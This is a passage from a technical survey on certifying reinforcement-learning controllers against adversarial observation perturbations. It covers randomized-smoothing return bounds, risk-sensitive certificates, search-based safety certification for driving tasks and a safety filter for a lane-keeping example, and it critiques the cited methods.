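The budget τ limits the square root of the sum of the squared perturbation sizes over the whole run, so a longer run leaves less for each step.

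Suppose the lane vehicle starts in the middle of the road and receives a return of 1 if it stays on the road for 50 steps, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.3, it succeeds in about 99.8% of noisy runs. With 10,000 runs, the lower bound on this rate at 95% confidence is about 98.4%. The certified probability of success is then 88% for τ = 0.3, 56% for τ = 0.6 and 20% for τ = 0.9.

A total budget of 0.6 allows one error of 0.6, or an error of 0.085 at each of the 50 steps. Without the added noise, the vehicle withstands an error of 0.6 at every step forever. The certificate is so much weaker because it uses only the outcomes of the noisy runs and has to hold for any system that could have produced them. Using only those outcomes also allows it to work for a network of any size, without a model of the dynamics.

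Wang and colleagues report that certified returns fall rapidly to zero as the perturbation budget grows. Their training method, CAMP, rewards a wider margin between the chosen action and the alternatives at each step. To keep training stable, the network also learns to imitate a second network trained in the ordinary way. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods, but it applies only to controllers that choose from a discrete set of actions.

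The certificate covers only the controller with added noise. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate to about 65% for all the policies tested, even without an attack. The recommended controller therefore runs without the noise, so the certificate guarantees nothing about it and serves only as a check on how smoothly it responds.

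### Lower bounds that count rare disasters

In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended smoothing certificates to a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero.

A controller with a return of 10 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest has an average return of 9.9, but this measure gives 7.3 when β = −0.6.

The attacker's false observations change how likely each run is. Li and colleagues replace the set of distributions over runs that the attacker could cause with a larger, simpler set, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the attack-free one. They then find the worst distribution in that larger set by convex optimisation, using sampled runs and a 99% confidence margin.

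The larger set can be very large. For a budget ε on the sum of the absolute errors over a run, the distance is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. In Li and colleagues' Lunar Lander task, σ is 0.05, so a budget of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.68. A budget of 0.2 gives 0.95, which lets the calculation shift up to 95% of the probability to the worst runs. They plot budgets up to 1, and over most of that range the bound can hardly be better than the result of the worst runs.

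Training with a negative β also generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. In a machine-maintenance task, moderately cautious controllers repaired the machine earlier, which made their decisions less sensitive to a wrong reading, while very cautious ones repaired it too often. The bound is loose, which suggests another explanation for the results at large budgets. It depends mainly on the worst runs, so training that improves those runs will raise it.

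The proof also has a gap, because Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They report that Kumar and colleagues proved that, for perturbations limited in Euclidean length, one can derive a smoothing bound as if the attacker used the whole budget at the first step. That result may well justify the assumption here, but Li and colleagues' derivation does not cover later perturbations. Their printed algorithm also applies the exponential at every step instead of once at the end. This is probably a misprint, but if the program does the same, the published bounds are wrong.

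### Certifying safety instead of return

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that attacks are rare, so a car under attack needs only to avoid crashing, even if it drives inefficiently. In their controller, one network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second chooses an action based on those positions. This separation lets them define "unsafe" by true positions, such as being within one unit of another vehicle.

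The certificate comes from a search over the actions that an attacker could cause:

1. Bound the positions that the first network could report for any permitted image.
2. Bound the value of each action over those positions, and list every action that the second network might choose.
3. Simulate each listed action from the true state, and repeat the process from each resulting state until the horizon.
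4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, try a larger budget. Otherwise, return the last budget that passed.

The budget limits the change to each image, so, unlike a smoothing budget, it does not shrink as the run gets longer. The search covered horizons of 5, 10 and 15 decisions and was manageable because most perturbations left the action unchanged. It visited less than 5% of the possible branches at the shortest horizon and less than 0.001% at the longest.

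In three simulated driving tasks, neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training gave controllers a meaningful certified budget. Training that used output bounds for both the whole controller and the position estimates gave the best balance of normal return and certified safety. The training budgets were at most 3/255 per pixel. The certified budgets appear only in graphs, and they are loose partly because steps 1 and 2 may list actions that no permitted image can cause.

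The method needs a deterministic system, a known starting state and a simulator that can continue from any state. If the other cars behave differently from those in the simulator, the certificate no longer applies.

A short horizon can also certify a vehicle that can no longer recover. If the lane vehicle starts in the middle, with steering limited to 0.15 and sensor errors of up to 0.6, it cannot leave the road before step 14, so it would pass a ten-step safety check. But an attacker can push it past 0.75, where recovery is impossible, by step 5. The check becomes useful if the designer defines every position beyond 0.75 as unsafe, which requires knowing where recovery becomes impossible.

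### Which classes have certificates

The neural-network certificates described here all cover the observation class:

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Budget | Horizon | How loose it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane vehicle, by hand | Stays in the lane | Error at each step | Unlimited | Exact |
| Output bounds in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* | Same action | Change per pixel at each step | One step, or a run if every step passes | From 100% of actions certified to 47.5%, depending on the game |
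| Smoothing, in Wang and colleagues | Expected return with added noise | Total over the run | One run of fixed length | Falls quickly to zero |
| Li and colleagues | Risk-adjusted return with added noise | Total over the run, but derived for the first observation | One run of fixed length | Close to the worst runs at large budgets |
| Wu and colleagues | No unsafe state | Change to each image | 5 to 15 decisions | Depends on the output bounds |

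Altered actions have received less attention, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes the same of robustness research generally. A search like that of Wu and colleagues could probably cover them. It would not need to bound the network's output, because the budget directly determines which actions the system might execute. But the search would grow much faster because it would branch at every step.

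Proofs of robustness to changed dynamics exist where the model is simple enough. The small-gain theorem covers linear loops, and robust MDP methods cover systems with finitely many states. Wu and colleagues also cite methods for verifying neural-network controllers, most of which assume few state variables and few inputs. None of these methods covers a camera-guided controller on a robot of uncertain mass. The certificates in the table also do not cover delays or simultaneous changes to several components. Reward perturbations require no certificate once the policy has stopped learning.

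It may be easier to certify a safety filter than the network behind it. Suppose the lane vehicle's sensor error is at most e, its action error at most b, and its growth factor rises by at most D. If the filter replaces any command a that does not satisfy

|1.2o + a| ≤ 1 − 1.2e − b − D,

the vehicle stays in its lane whatever the network does, provided that the right-hand side is not negative. With e = 0.35, b = 0.25 and D = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.08, so the filter can protect the vehicle from the combination of small changes that took it off the road under the rule −0.7o. The motor must be able to steer by up to about 1.54, and the designer needs a correct model and correct limits on all three changes. A one-step delay would invalidate the guarantee, because the filter steers almost as hard as the rule −1.2o, which a delay makes unstable.
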